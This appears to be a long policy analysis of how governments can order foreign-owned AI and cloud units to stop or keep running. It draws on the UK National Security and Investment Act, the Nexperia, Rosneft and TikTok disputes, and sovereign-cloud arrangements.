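Section 29 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* requires the government to publish a notice of every final order, summarising the order, its effect and the reasons for it. The minister can leave out anything that would harm national security or someone's commercial interests. The Vodafone and Three notice fits on a single page. The minister can also remove sensitive passages from the copies of the order served on the people who must comply with it.

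The government's annual report does not explain what conditions the orders imposed, according to Mondaq's *Insights From The Latest UK National Security And Investment Act Report*. In the FTDI case, the High Court judge called the relevant parts of the order "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive", but upheld the order because internal documents showed that the minister had proper reasons.

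An unpublished halt clause could therefore already exist. Officials might well want to keep its triggers secret, so its absence from the published notices is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Who can stop the work, and who can forbid it to stop?

No published condition lets the minister stop a company's ordinary work. The closest is the forced sale, which changes the owner but leaves the factory running. The committees at Vodafone and BT oversee and report on sensitive work, but the notices do not include a power for them to halt it.

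Ministers have gone further in forbidding companies to stop. Oxford Nanoscience must manufacture in Britain, which is close to an order to continue because it cannot close its British factory. Scott lists keeping existing operations in the United Kingdom among the typical requirements. A similar condition could require an AI unit to keep its data centre open and its model available to British hospitals.

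The Act also lets the minister give loans, guarantees and other financial help as a result of a final order, which might keep a unit running if its parent stopped funding it. According to Scott, the annual reports record no such help so far. The unit would still need software updates from its parent, and the minister could order the parent to supply them from abroad only if the parent had one of the required links to the United Kingdom.

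As under the usual CFIUS terms, the parent keeps its power as owner to close the unit unless a condition removes that power. If a security committee were the unit's only ring-fence, the unit would therefore probably obey a halt order that A's government sent through the parent.

### Could an order include a standing power to halt?

Suppose a foreign company buys a British AI laboratory, and the Secretary of State wants the power to stop the laboratory's work at any time. An order under the Act might read: "The company must stop training and running its models within one hour of receiving written notice from the Secretary of State."

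The wording of section 26 supports such a clause. An order could require a person to switch off a model or to refrain from training one. The section also refers to provision made "by or under" a final order, which suggests Parliament expected some requirements to come later, from instructions the order authorises. The minister could give an appointed supervisor the power to stop the machines, and the order need not have an end date.

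British judges have also deferred to ministers in the two challenges they have decided. In the Upp case, the High Court accepted that the owners could bear the loss from a forced sale without compensation. The Court of Appeal agreed in late 2025, although the Supreme Court has since given the owners permission to appeal. In the FTDI case, the court gave great weight to the government's assessment of the risk and accepted that it justified "significantly intrusive measures".

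A lawyer for the laboratory would reply that the clause is too loosely connected to the takeover. The order's terms must address a risk that comes from the trigger event, and CFIUS is under a similar limit. The minister could justify a power to switch off the model as protection against interference by the foreign owner, but not as protection against misuse that would be just as likely under a British owner.

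The lawyer could also rely on the word "particular". An order to stop all work whenever a minister chooses could mean a one-day pause or the end of the business, and the laboratory could not know in advance which. The clause would also have to be proportionate, so the minister would need to explain why a security committee or a sale to a safer owner would not be enough. The owners of Upp and FTDI could at least sell their shares, whereas the owners of an AI laboratory that must never run its models again may have little left to sell.

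The arguments for the power are stronger if the clause is narrow. A court would probably uphold an order to stop if the parent obtains the weights, changes the model without permission or receives secret instructions from its government, because each of these is a particular act and the risk comes from the new owner. A minister worried about AI would most want a power to stop the laboratory whenever its model seems dangerous, but that power would be much easier to challenge.

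### The need for an acquisition

The minister can use section 26 only if an acquisition has taken place or is about to. The Act covers only deals from 12 November 2020 onward, so the minister could not call in Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI laboratory DeepMind, however dangerous DeepMind's next model might be. The minister would need a new trigger event or some other power.

A new trigger event might not be hard to find, because the Act covers assets as well as companies. If a foreign parent opens a unit in Manchester and licenses it to use the weights, the unit gains a new right to use software. On a literal reading, that is a trigger event, even though nobody has bought a company. If the model would be dangerous whoever ran it, the minister could argue that the licence created the danger in Britain.

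Under this argument, the Act would cover AI units that a foreign investor builds from scratch, which CFIUS generally cannot review. But that would turn a law about acquisitions into something close to a licensing system for AI, and a court might hesitate to read the Act that way. The argument also fails once the unit trains a new model by itself, because the unit created the new weights and, on a natural reading of the Act, did not acquire them from anyone.

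### An order and a contract

| | UK final order | CFIUS mitigation agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides the terms | The minister, after considering the parties' arguments | The companies and the government, although CFIUS can also impose conditions |
| Later changes | The minister can vary the order without consent | Normally need the companies' agreement |
| Conduct abroad | Only people and companies with a specified link to the United Kingdom | Whatever the parties promise |
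| Breach | Prison, fines or an injunction | Fines, or a reopened review that can end in a forced sale |
| Publication | A short official notice | Confidential |

The two forms are more alike before a deal closes than they appear in the table. A buyer that dislikes the minister's proposed conditions can abandon the deal, just as it can refuse to sign an American agreement. Parties withdrew four of the deals that the British government called in during the year to March 2026. Companies that want approval also have a strong reason to tell the minister which conditions they could accept.

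The difference matters more after a deal closes. 58.com had owned Gumtree for two years when the UK government imposed the conditions, which were binding without 58.com's signature. CFIUS can also impose conditions on a completed deal, but usually not on one it has already cleared.

A contract can be better for controlling the parent abroad, because the parent can promise in it to delete its own copy of the weights, wherever that copy is and whether or not the parent does business in the host state. If the parent had no British business, a British minister who wanted the same result might have to make such a promise a condition of approving the sale.

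An order is easier to adapt when a model becomes more capable. Suppose a British minister, rather than CFIUS, had approved the sale of the laboratory that later trained a model able to design a pathogen, and had attached a final order to the approval. The minister could vary that order without the laboratory's consent once the danger appeared. The Act does not repeat the full legal test for variations, but it requires the minister to give reasons, and a court would probably expect the new terms to address a risk from the foreign owner. The possibility of the owner's government obtaining the pathogen design could be such a risk.

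If the minister had cleared the sale without conditions, however, there would be no order to vary. The minister could call in the same sale again only if false or misleading information had materially affected the decision to clear it. A minister who expects an AI laboratory's models to become much more powerful therefore has a reason to impose at least a modest order at the time of the sale, provided the sale already creates some risk it can address.

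## What happened when two governments gave contrary orders

Few of the arrangements described so far have faced a contrary order from another government, but three disputes since 2020 come closer. The Netherlands took a veto over important decisions at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, and China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Germany put the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, under a trustee, and American sanctions on Rosneft later made it hard for the subsidiaries to do business. When the United States ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China required official permission to export the app's algorithm.

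### The Dutch order on Nexperia and China's reply

Nexperia, the Dutch company that the British government forced to sell Newport Wafer Fab, has its head office in Nijmegen and makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, owns it through Yuching Holding in Hong Kong. Nexperia also has subsidiaries with factories in China.

Nexperia's production crossed the same borders. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut these thin discs into chips, which they packaged and tested. Before the dispute, about 70% of shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

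On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He gave his reasons in a letter to parliament dated 19 November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He accused Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech and Nexperia's chief executive at the time, of improperly moving production equipment, money and technology to a foreign company outside Nexperia that Zhang controlled. Karremans also said there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had moved.

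The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reported that it covered 30 Nexperia entities worldwide. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or its future in Europe, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Karremans told parliament that this made the state a supervisor and was not a takeover of the company.

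Karremans said he had also designed the order so that Nexperia could, and had to, continue normal production at all its factories worldwide and continue all its exports.

On 1 October, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate how Zhang was running the business. The judges suspended him, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech dates the first of these measures to 1 October, while Nexperia cites a ruling of 7 October. Wingtech still owned the shares but had lost almost all the votes, much like the parent company under an American proxy agreement.

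The Dutch government says the court case was completely separate from its order, and the judges say the order played no part in their later decision to investigate. But the state took part in the proceedings. Sterling and Meijer report in *Wingtech Appeals Dutch Decision to Take Control of Nexperia* that the state's lawyers wrote to the court that there was a considerable risk that Wingtech would not comply with the order.

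China responded on 4 October, eight days before the Dutch order became public, by requiring a licence for deliveries to customers from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The two governments' orders now conflicted directly, since the Netherlands wanted the Dongguan plant to keep exporting and China forbade it to do so without permission. Exports stopped, and because the chips were in China, Dutch officials could not get them past Chinese customs.

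The stoppage soon hurt the carmakers whose supply the Dutch order was meant to protect. Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for alternatives, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

### Whose instructions the Chinese staff followed

The export licences affected what could leave China, but control of the Chinese plants was a separate matter. Nexperia's head office had formal control because it owned the companies that operated the plants, but it lost practical control within weeks.

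In October, Wingtech sent letters telling employees in China to follow only the local branch's orders and ignore those from the Netherlands, according to unnamed sources cited in Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. Soon afterwards, the Chinese business began selling only to customers in China and only in yuan. It had previously dealt in dollars and other foreign currencies.

Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), published by the head office in Nijmegen on 14 November, described a wider breakdown. It said the Chinese entities were ignoring lawful instructions, refusing to pay for wafers and directing customers to pay into bank accounts that the head office had not authorised. They had also taken the corporate seals, the stamps that Chinese companies use in place of a signature, so local managers could sign contracts and deal with banks without the head office's agreement.

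This is one side's account. Wingtech accused the Dutch side of plotting to build a supply chain without China and shut the owner out for good. But the split itself is not in doubt. In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found, in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, that the Chinese divisions had broken away from the European and South-East Asian ones after the court removed Zhang.

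There is no public evidence that Beijing told the workers to disobey the head office. It may not have needed to, because their managers, wages and the courts that would hear any dispute with their employer were all in China. Although Wingtech had lost its votes in Nijmegen, people in Dongguan still treated it as the owner.

The Malaysian and Philippine plants are also thousands of kilometres from Nijmegen, but they kept working and delivering as usual under the new management. Directors chosen by a Dutch court could therefore control factories abroad, as long as neither the local government nor the old owner's local managers resisted.

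The head office still had some influence over Dongguan because it supplied the plant's wafers. On 26 October it stopped sending them, saying the plant had not paid, though it kept selling wafers directly to customers. The Chinese managers called the stoppage "extremely irresponsible".

The wafer cutoff didn't halt the Chinese business for long. In December the Chinese unit told customers that it had enough Chinese-made wafers for all of 2026. By August, less than 11 months after the cutoff, it was in mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers, its top executive claimed in Zhang Jie's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*. The executive had an interest in presenting the unit favourably, and the head office had warned customers in November 2025 that it could not vouch for chips made in China after 13 October.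 Still, the unit was clearly operating. Nexperia's products are simple and Chinese firms can make similar wafers, so a business that depended on rarer parts might not have recovered so quickly.

### From a government dispute to a dispute between courts

The governments backed down first. On 1 November 2025, the United States and China announced an agreement that included resuming Nexperia's exports, and Beijing began granting exemptions to individual companies. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the suspension "a constructive step" and described China's measures as a show of goodwill. He kept one duty in force, which requires Nexperia to inform him when it moves production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

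The Dutch order had lasted 50 days of its planned year. Chinese pressure had led the Netherlands to give it up, but China could not undo the court's measures. Zhang remained suspended, and the administrator kept the voting rights. On 11 February 2026 the judges ordered a full investigation and left the measures in place. In July the two governments agreed that the companies should settle the dispute by consultation (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*).

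The companies sued each other instead. In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia entities and managers in China, claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). In August, a Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets in that case. It also froze Nexperia's stakes in four of its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). By October, Nexperia's head office had asked for financial information about those subsidiaries and received no substantive response, as Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reported.

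In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese companies in Amsterdam. According to Wingtech, Nexperia wants $2 billion for breaches of internal agreements and the building of a rival supply chain.

The courts then issued conflicting orders. On 2 November the Dongguan court barred several Nexperia entities and managers from selling or transferring shares, assets and intellectual property. The fine for disobedience is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from using that ruling to stop Nexperia from selling assets or to block the search for a long-term solution. It also gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan.

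Most of the Dutch obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech, as reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech said on 16 November that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

The Dutch fines are hundreds of times larger than the Chinese ones, but they will matter only if someone can collect them. Wingtech's most obvious asset within Dutch reach is its stake in Nexperia. The Dongguan court has a similar hold over Nexperia through the frozen Chinese subsidiaries. Each court can hurt the other side by seizing property on its own territory, but a Dutch judgment alone will not get managers from Nijmegen back into the Dongguan plant, nor will a Chinese one return the Hamburg wafer factory to Wingtech.

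Wingtech says the court-appointed officials have proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are seeking to divide the company, but say Wingtech has in effect already separated the Chinese part. The officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a minority or majority stake. If the plan went ahead, ownership would be split between the same two parts of the company whose staff have obeyed different orders since October 2025.

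### Germany controlled Rosneft's refineries but needed an American licence

The staff of Rosneft's German subsidiaries never rebelled. In September 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German government used its Energy Security Act to place Rosneft Deutschland and RN Refining & Marketing under the trusteeship of the Federal Network Agency, Germany's energy regulator. One aim was to stop them from using Russian oil, according to Deutschlandfunk's *US-Regierung nimmt Rosneft Deutschland von Sanktionen aus* (2026). The companies own shares in three refineries, which account for about 12% of Germany's refining capacity. One of them, the PCK refinery in Schwedt, is a main fuel supplier to Berlin.

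The regulator ran the companies, but Rosneft still owned them. For three years this mattered little outside Germany. On 22 October 2025, the United States put Rosneft on its main sanctions list. American sanctions also apply to companies in which a listed owner holds 50% or more, whoever manages them. The German government insisted that the German business was "decoupled" from its Russian parent, according to Dawn's *US lifts curbs on Russian oil giant’s German subsidiary* (2026), but the ownership rule still covered the subsidiaries.

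The Americans had no authority to give orders to the refineries and didn't try. Sanctions put pressure on the businesses a company deals with. American banks are forbidden to handle payments for a company on the sanctions list, and a foreign bank that does so risks losing access to the American financial system. A refinery whose suppliers won't sell it crude oil and whose banks won't process its payments has to stop, even if its managers, workers and government all want it to continue.

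Germany therefore needed a US licence. On 29 October 2025, the US Treasury authorised transactions with Rosneft's two German subsidiaries until 29 April 2026, Reuters reported. The US government had suggested a six-month deadline for Germany to settle who owned the business. Britain, which had also sanctioned Rosneft, issued its own licence, according to Interfax's *OFAC license for Rosneft's German assets issued* (2025).

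The problem persisted under a temporary licence. In January 2026, when the licence had more than three months left, PCK's managers warned the German government that the sanctions were hampering the refinery's business and could endanger Berlin's fuel supply, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026), citing Reuters. A supplier negotiating a long contract would have reason to worry about what would happen after 29 April, when the licence was due to expire.

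In December 2025 the German government proposed placing the assets in a trust under public law, which would have put them under the control of a German legal entity and might have satisfied the American rules. It also looked for a buyer but did not nationalise the assets.

On 5 March 2026, before the old licence expired, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) replaced it with *General License No. 129A* (2026), which has no expiry date. The German government had lobbied for this, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Kommersant, and fighting in the Middle East had made US allies more anxious about fuel. The new licence permits people to deal with the two companies but still describes them as "blocked persons", so they remain under sanctions. OFAC can revoke it at any time.

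The trusteeship has held inside Germany. By October 2026 it had become indefinite and Rosneft's lawsuit against it was on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026), a German news report based on a government answer. The German state controlled the managers, the buildings and the workforce, far more than the Dutch had in Dongguan, but the refineries still needed a foreign government's permission to trade normally.

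Washington wanted to put pressure on Moscow, not Berlin, and was willing to prevent the damage that German refineries would suffer as a side effect. Rosneft Deutschland is therefore weak evidence of how long a refinery could survive if the United States wanted it closed. It is better evidence of who can cause a stoppage, because the United States came close to causing one through the company's banks and customers, although it had no staff on the site and no stake in the company.

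### How Beijing got a say in the sale of TikTok

China used a third method against the American attempt to separate TikTok from ByteDance. It legally restricted the technology a buyer would want and left the company itself alone.

On 28 August 2020, two weeks after President Trump's order to sell, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology revised their catalogue of controlled technology exports to restrict systems that use data analysis to push personalised information to users. TikTok's recommendation engine fits that description, so ByteDance could no longer promise it to an American buyer unless Chinese officials granted an export licence. The company said it would comply with the new restriction.

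In March 2023, on the day TikTok's chief executive testified in Congress, China's commerce ministry said it would firmly oppose a forced sale and that any sale involving the export of technology needed its approval. ByteDance could in theory have obeyed both governments by selling the app and keeping the algorithm that chooses the videos, but few buyers would pay the full price for TikTok without it.

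The American law of April 2024 could take TikTok offline in the United States. Keeping the app running under a new owner with the same algorithm required an export licence from Chinese officials, which the law could not force them to issue.

Beijing also used its consent to a sale to bargain over trade. In April 2025 Trump said a deal had been nearly complete but China had changed its position because of his new tariffs. The two governments agreed on the outline of a sale at trade talks in Madrid that September, and a Chinese official said it would include a licence for the algorithm.

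More than five years passed between Trump's first order and the sale. China's export rule was only one cause of the delay, since TikTok spent much of that time in court or negotiating over Project Texas. The rule's effect is easier to see in the final terms, under which ByteDance kept the technology China had restricted and licensed it to the joint venture.

### Would a negotiated arrangement have held better?

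The Nexperia case can be read as a story about haste. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court against the October rulings, arguing that judges who decided "in a single day" had followed a flawed procedure, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. Some Dutch politicians also thought the government had handled the matter badly. In a December 2025 debate, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, a Volt member accepted that the state had needed to act but compared the minister, Karremans, to a driver who accelerates without updating the navigation, and asked whether he had properly judged how China would react. Karremans conceded that he could have handled parts of it better.

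On this view, a patiently negotiated agreement with approved directors and limits on moving technology would have protected Dutch interests without provoking Beijing. Such an agreement might well have helped, because if independent directors had been able to stop Zhang from moving patents and equipment, the minister would have had less reason to use an emergency law, and China might never have imposed its export controls.

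But the Netherlands had already tried negotiation, and Nexperia's cooperation lasted only while it required little of Wingtech, breaking down when the ministry most needed it. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs said in an earlier letter to parliament, dated 14 October 2025, that Nexperia had itself started voluntary talks in late 2023 about the risks to economic security, and that the talks had gone well. The Enterprise Chamber later found signs that Zhang changed course when sanctions threatened the company. Nexperia stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry, cut the powers of its European managers and announced that it would dismiss them.

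Those agreements seem to have been voluntary, and their terms are not public. We can learn little from their failure about binding contracts with penalties, like the ones DCSA and CFIUS use. A binding contract could have given the Netherlands a stronger legal claim and more warning. But it would have bound only Nexperia and perhaps Wingtech, and neither company could have guaranteed that Chinese customs officers would let the chips leave Dongguan.

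The German case is harder to blame on haste. When the American sanctions arrived, the trusteeship had been running for three years under professional managers, and the staff had not revolted. The ownership had triggered the sanctions, so more careful preparation would have helped only if it had changed the ownership. A sale or nationalisation could have done this, and Germany had had time for either.

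Negotiation produced results in all three disputes, but mostly when governments negotiated with each other. Nexperia's chips began leaving China again after talks between Washington and Beijing, with Dutch and European officials also involved. Germany got its open-ended licence by lobbying the United States, and TikTok's sale went through once China agreed to it. The American and British ring-fences bind companies and their owners, but the owner's home government does not normally sign them, so it breaks no promise if it later objects.

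Both governments had withdrawn or relaxed their measures by the end of November 2025, but Nexperia was still split along national lines a year later, according to Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. By then the Chinese business had its own wafers, customers and bank accounts, and the head office was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace it.

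## Ring-fenced cloud and AI units, and who can physically stop them

Nexperia's Chinese business survived the loss of its European wafers because it had its own factory and could buy wafers locally. A cloud or AI unit that lost its parent would need working computers, people who could log in to them, the keys to its encrypted files and, if it ran an AI model, a copy of the weights. American technology companies now sell Europeans cloud services (computing power and software that customers rent over a network) that are supposed to keep running if the parent is cut off. Most of these services are not AI developers' units, but each depends on an American company that the US government can give orders to.

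### Amazon's separate cloud in Germany

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg on 15 January 2026. Amazon ring-fenced it voluntarily to win customers such as ministries, hospitals and banks, and plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in it by 2040, according to PPC Land. That investment would give the German authorities a lot to seize if Amazon defied them.

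Four German companies run AWS's sovereign cloud, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One employs the operating staff, another owns the infrastructure, a third holds the certificates that prove the services are genuine, and the fourth is the parent company of the other three. Only staff who live in the European Union control daily operations, and AWS is gradually restricting those jobs to EU citizens. An advisory board of five EU citizens must act in the sovereign cloud's best interest, but AWS lists three of them as Amazon employees.

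Amazon (2026) claims that the cloud has no critical dependencies outside the EU and could run indefinitely if it lost contact with the rest of the world. In exceptional cases, authorised European staff can use a replica of the source code to maintain the services without their American colleagues.

AWS tested part of this claim on 24 October 2026. It disconnected the cloud from its global network for several hours and switched off the system that passes limited operational data, according to ETN's *AWS todisti*, a Finnish technology news report. Traffic moved to the public internet, staff in the EU kept the services running, and AWS reported no disruption to customers. This is AWS's own account, but it is reasonable evidence that the cloud can run for a few hours without Amazon's network. It shows little about whether the cloud could run for a year without new software or replacement chips.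 AWS also didn't test what the staff would do if Amazon told them to switch the cloud off.

The customer contract may allow AWS to follow such an instruction. Under AWS's (2025) addendum, the company must give customers at least 12 months' notice before closing the cloud, unless closing it is "necessary to comply with law", in which case it must give only as much notice as is reasonably practicable. The clause does not limit "law" to European law, so AWS could argue that an American order counts. A European customer could reply that its contract is with an AWS company in Luxembourg, which has to follow European law.

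Amazon also remains the owner. Under German law, the owner of a limited company can normally give its managing directors binding instructions. AWS has written extra rights for the directors and the advisory board into the company's articles, and it promises 12 months' notice of any material change to them. It can skip the notice if the whole advisory board agrees that the change would not harm the cloud's independence, so either of the two independent members could require notice by refusing to agree. AWS can also skip the notice if the law requires the change.

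### Demands for data and orders to stop

European worries about American clouds have mostly concerned data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with the proper legal process, demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever those companies store it. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* recounts that Congress passed the act during a court fight over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. AWS replies that since 2020, when it began reporting the figure, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States, and that it can hand over only what it is technically able to access.

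That reply does not cover an order to stop. A company that cannot read a customer's files may still be able to turn off the computer that holds them, and the US government would use sanctions or export controls, not the CLOUD Act, to order it to do so.

Some European governments have decided that American ownership is itself too risky. Switzerland's justice minister stopped a plan to use AWS for the country's electronic ID. The Dutch government blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which supports the Netherlands' national login system, and reaffirmed the ban on 13 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus*, there is no public evidence that American authorities have sought data from the login system.

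On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four tiers of cloud sovereignty. According to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), the CLOUD Act would prevent any American provider from legally meeting the proposal's standards. The US government also thinks the proposal would shut American companies out of sensitive projects. In a cable of 23 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments by 19 December. The Commission says its proposal keeps Europe open to like-minded partners.

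### Microsoft's promise to go to court

In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. If Microsoft were losing the case, European partners would get access to computer code stored in Switzerland, Fortune reported.

The promise has been part of Microsoft's standard data protection terms since September 2025. Microsoft says it covers the European Commission and the national, federal and regional governments of EU members, the United Kingdom and several other European countries. That list does not include private AI companies that rent Microsoft's computers, so the unit in the running example could not rely on the promise even if state B's ministries could.

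A promise to sue is also weaker than a promise to keep running. Anthropic thought the June 2026 directive was a mistake but obeyed it the same day. Microsoft could challenge an order and still have to comply during the case, unless a judge suspended the order. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* calls the pledge hollow, partly because it covers orders to cut customers off but not demands for their data. Microsoft has separately committed to challenge data demands when it has a lawful basis. For a halt order, though, the cut-off promise is the relevant one, and its value depends on what happens if Microsoft loses.

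*One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), a progress report by two Microsoft executives, describes Microsoft's partnership with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, to keep services going in a crisis. Delos in Germany and Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini in France, offer versions of Microsoft's cloud that their own staff run separately from the public one. If Microsoft had to break off relations with Delos, it could stop sending software updates, but Delos's staff would still control the machines.

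Google has a similar arrangement with the French defence company Thales. Their joint venture, S3NS, has France's security certificate for sensitive government work and a place in a European Commission cloud programme worth up to €180 million. An executive at T-Systems, a German provider of competing services, cited the International Criminal Court's temporary loss of access to Microsoft services and American limits on exports of some AI models as reasons for customers to want such services, according to Berro and Ersen in *Europes cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant*.

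### AI services in Abu Dhabi and Germany

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Despite its name, the "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that governs the security work is between the two companies. They drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, according to Microsoft (2024), and promised to follow US and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI.

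Only the host state backed most of the ring-fences in earlier sections. Here the supplier's home government helped to shape the terms, so it would be less likely to object later. The public description is too general to show whether either government could order a data centre to stop. The partnership grew in March 2025, when Abu Dhabi's government signed a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, for a sovereign cloud to run government services, according to the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025).

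OpenAI's German project is closer to the running example because it would provide AI models. SAP (2025) announced OpenAI for Germany in September 2025 as a service for public employees, with a launch planned for 2026. It would run on Delos Cloud, which uses Microsoft's technology, and OpenAI described the same plan. Two of the three companies supplying the service would therefore be American. If Delos's data centres held the model's weights and the keys to them, German civil servants could keep using the model after an American cut-off. But if their questions had to travel to OpenAI's own servers, the service would end as soon as OpenAI stopped processing them.

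### What it takes to stop a service

Ownership is one of the slowest ways to stop a unit. The times below are rough estimates for a service already running in the host state.

| Means of control | Who usually holds it | How fast its withdrawal would stop the service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal ownership | The parent, through its shares | Days to months, because the owner may have to replace managers first |
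| Local managers | People in the host state, usually chosen by the parent | Hours if they order a shutdown; weeks or longer if they resign |
| Administrator access | The unit's engineers, the parent's, or both | Minutes if someone uses it to switch the machines off |
| Encryption keys | The customer, the cloud operator or the parent | Minutes to weeks, depending on when the machines next need the key |
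| Model weights | The developer, and the unit if it has its own copy | Seconds if the model runs on the parent's machines; never if the unit keeps a copy |
| Software updates | The parent | Months or years, unless the software needs regular permission to run |
| Chips | The unit for installed chips; foreign suppliers for new ones | Years, as old chips fail |
| Power | The local grid company, under the host state's law | Seconds without backup; a day or more with generators |

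The parent of an ordinary multinational holds many of these, but a ring-fence can leave a parent with little more than ownership and updates. AWS has moved administrator access to Europe. It also lets customers manage their own encryption keys, and its *European Digital Sovereignty FAQs* describe an external key store for customers who want to keep their keys outside AWS. Those customers can stop AWS from processing their data by refusing it the key.

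Encryption keys could also give a parent a hidden way to halt the unit. A developer might send the unit encrypted weights and keep the key on a server in A. The unit's machines would fetch the key at startup, load the model into memory and answer questions normally for weeks. If the parent then withheld the key, each machine would keep working until it restarted, perhaps for a routine repair. It could not then reload the model, so the service would lose capacity with every restart. An inspector who only checked that the weights were in B would miss this dependence on the key.

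If the managers refuse to stop, the host state can also tell the local grid company to disconnect the site. The home state has to work through the parent company and its suppliers.

### A unit that runs a finished model

Suppose the unit in B is a simple business that answers questions from B's hospitals. It has 10,000 chips, its own engineers, a full copy of the weights and the keys to them. Its software can run without A's permission. A then orders the parent to end all support, and the parent obeys.

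The hospitals notice nothing that day. The parent's engineers lose their connection to the unit, but daily operations did not depend on it. Money stops coming from A, but the hospitals still pay their bills. By the following month, the unit has missed a security update, and its own engineers have to fix the vulnerability. They may do it badly because they did not write the software.

The chips wear out slowly. If 5% failed every year and the unit could not replace them, it would have 9,500 after one year and about 9,000 after two. The unit could serve fewer hospitals at busy times or make them wait longer for answers. It might lose more as its model becomes outdated while the parent's customers in A get better ones. A hospital might eventually switch to another supplier, but a halt order that takes years to work is of little use against a model that A considers dangerous today.

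Companies already sell this kind of independence. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel say Microsoft's customers can run AI models on their own machines, even at sites with no outside connection. A parent company cannot remotely switch off a model on a disconnected machine, but the customer can still switch it off.

A unit that only passes questions to the parent's servers would have none of this protection. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off its two models in June. A customer in Berlin could have lost access to the models even with perfect local managers and its own power station.

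### A unit that trains a new model

Now suppose the same unit is training the company's next model. The chips and electricity are in B, but the training code comes from A, and 40 of the 60 researchers who understand it work from A by video call. They change the code every day to fix faults and adjust the run.

When A orders the parent to stop, the 40 researchers stop joining the calls. The unit keeps yesterday's copy of the code and the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The run may continue for a while, but when a group of chips fails or the model suddenly starts getting worse, the remaining 20 have to find out why. If the colleagues who designed that part of the system are all in A, the run could stay down for weeks.

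The unit might still finish this model, particularly if the cut-off came near the end of training. The next would be much harder, because it would need new methods and probably more chips. The researchers would also be much harder to replace than Nexperia's wafers were. B could pay for new ones, and some of the 40 might even move there, but rebuilding a team could take years, as TikTok said it would for its app.

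A's order would therefore disrupt training far more than running, though not immediately. The unit could still train its existing weights a little further on, say, hospital records, which takes far fewer chips and less expertise than building a new model from scratch. The result would probably fall behind the parent's next model, but it could still be useful to B, and dangerous if the original was.

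If B had its own strong researchers and the unit wrote its own code, A would lose its main hold over training and would have to rely on the supply of chips instead.

### Export licences as a lever

Export controls let a home state restrict that supply. American rules require a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to some countries, and successive administrations have repeatedly changed which chips and countries the requirement covers. The rules also apply to many chips that factories abroad make with American technology, so a unit that can't get a licence usually can't order the same chip from Taiwan instead.

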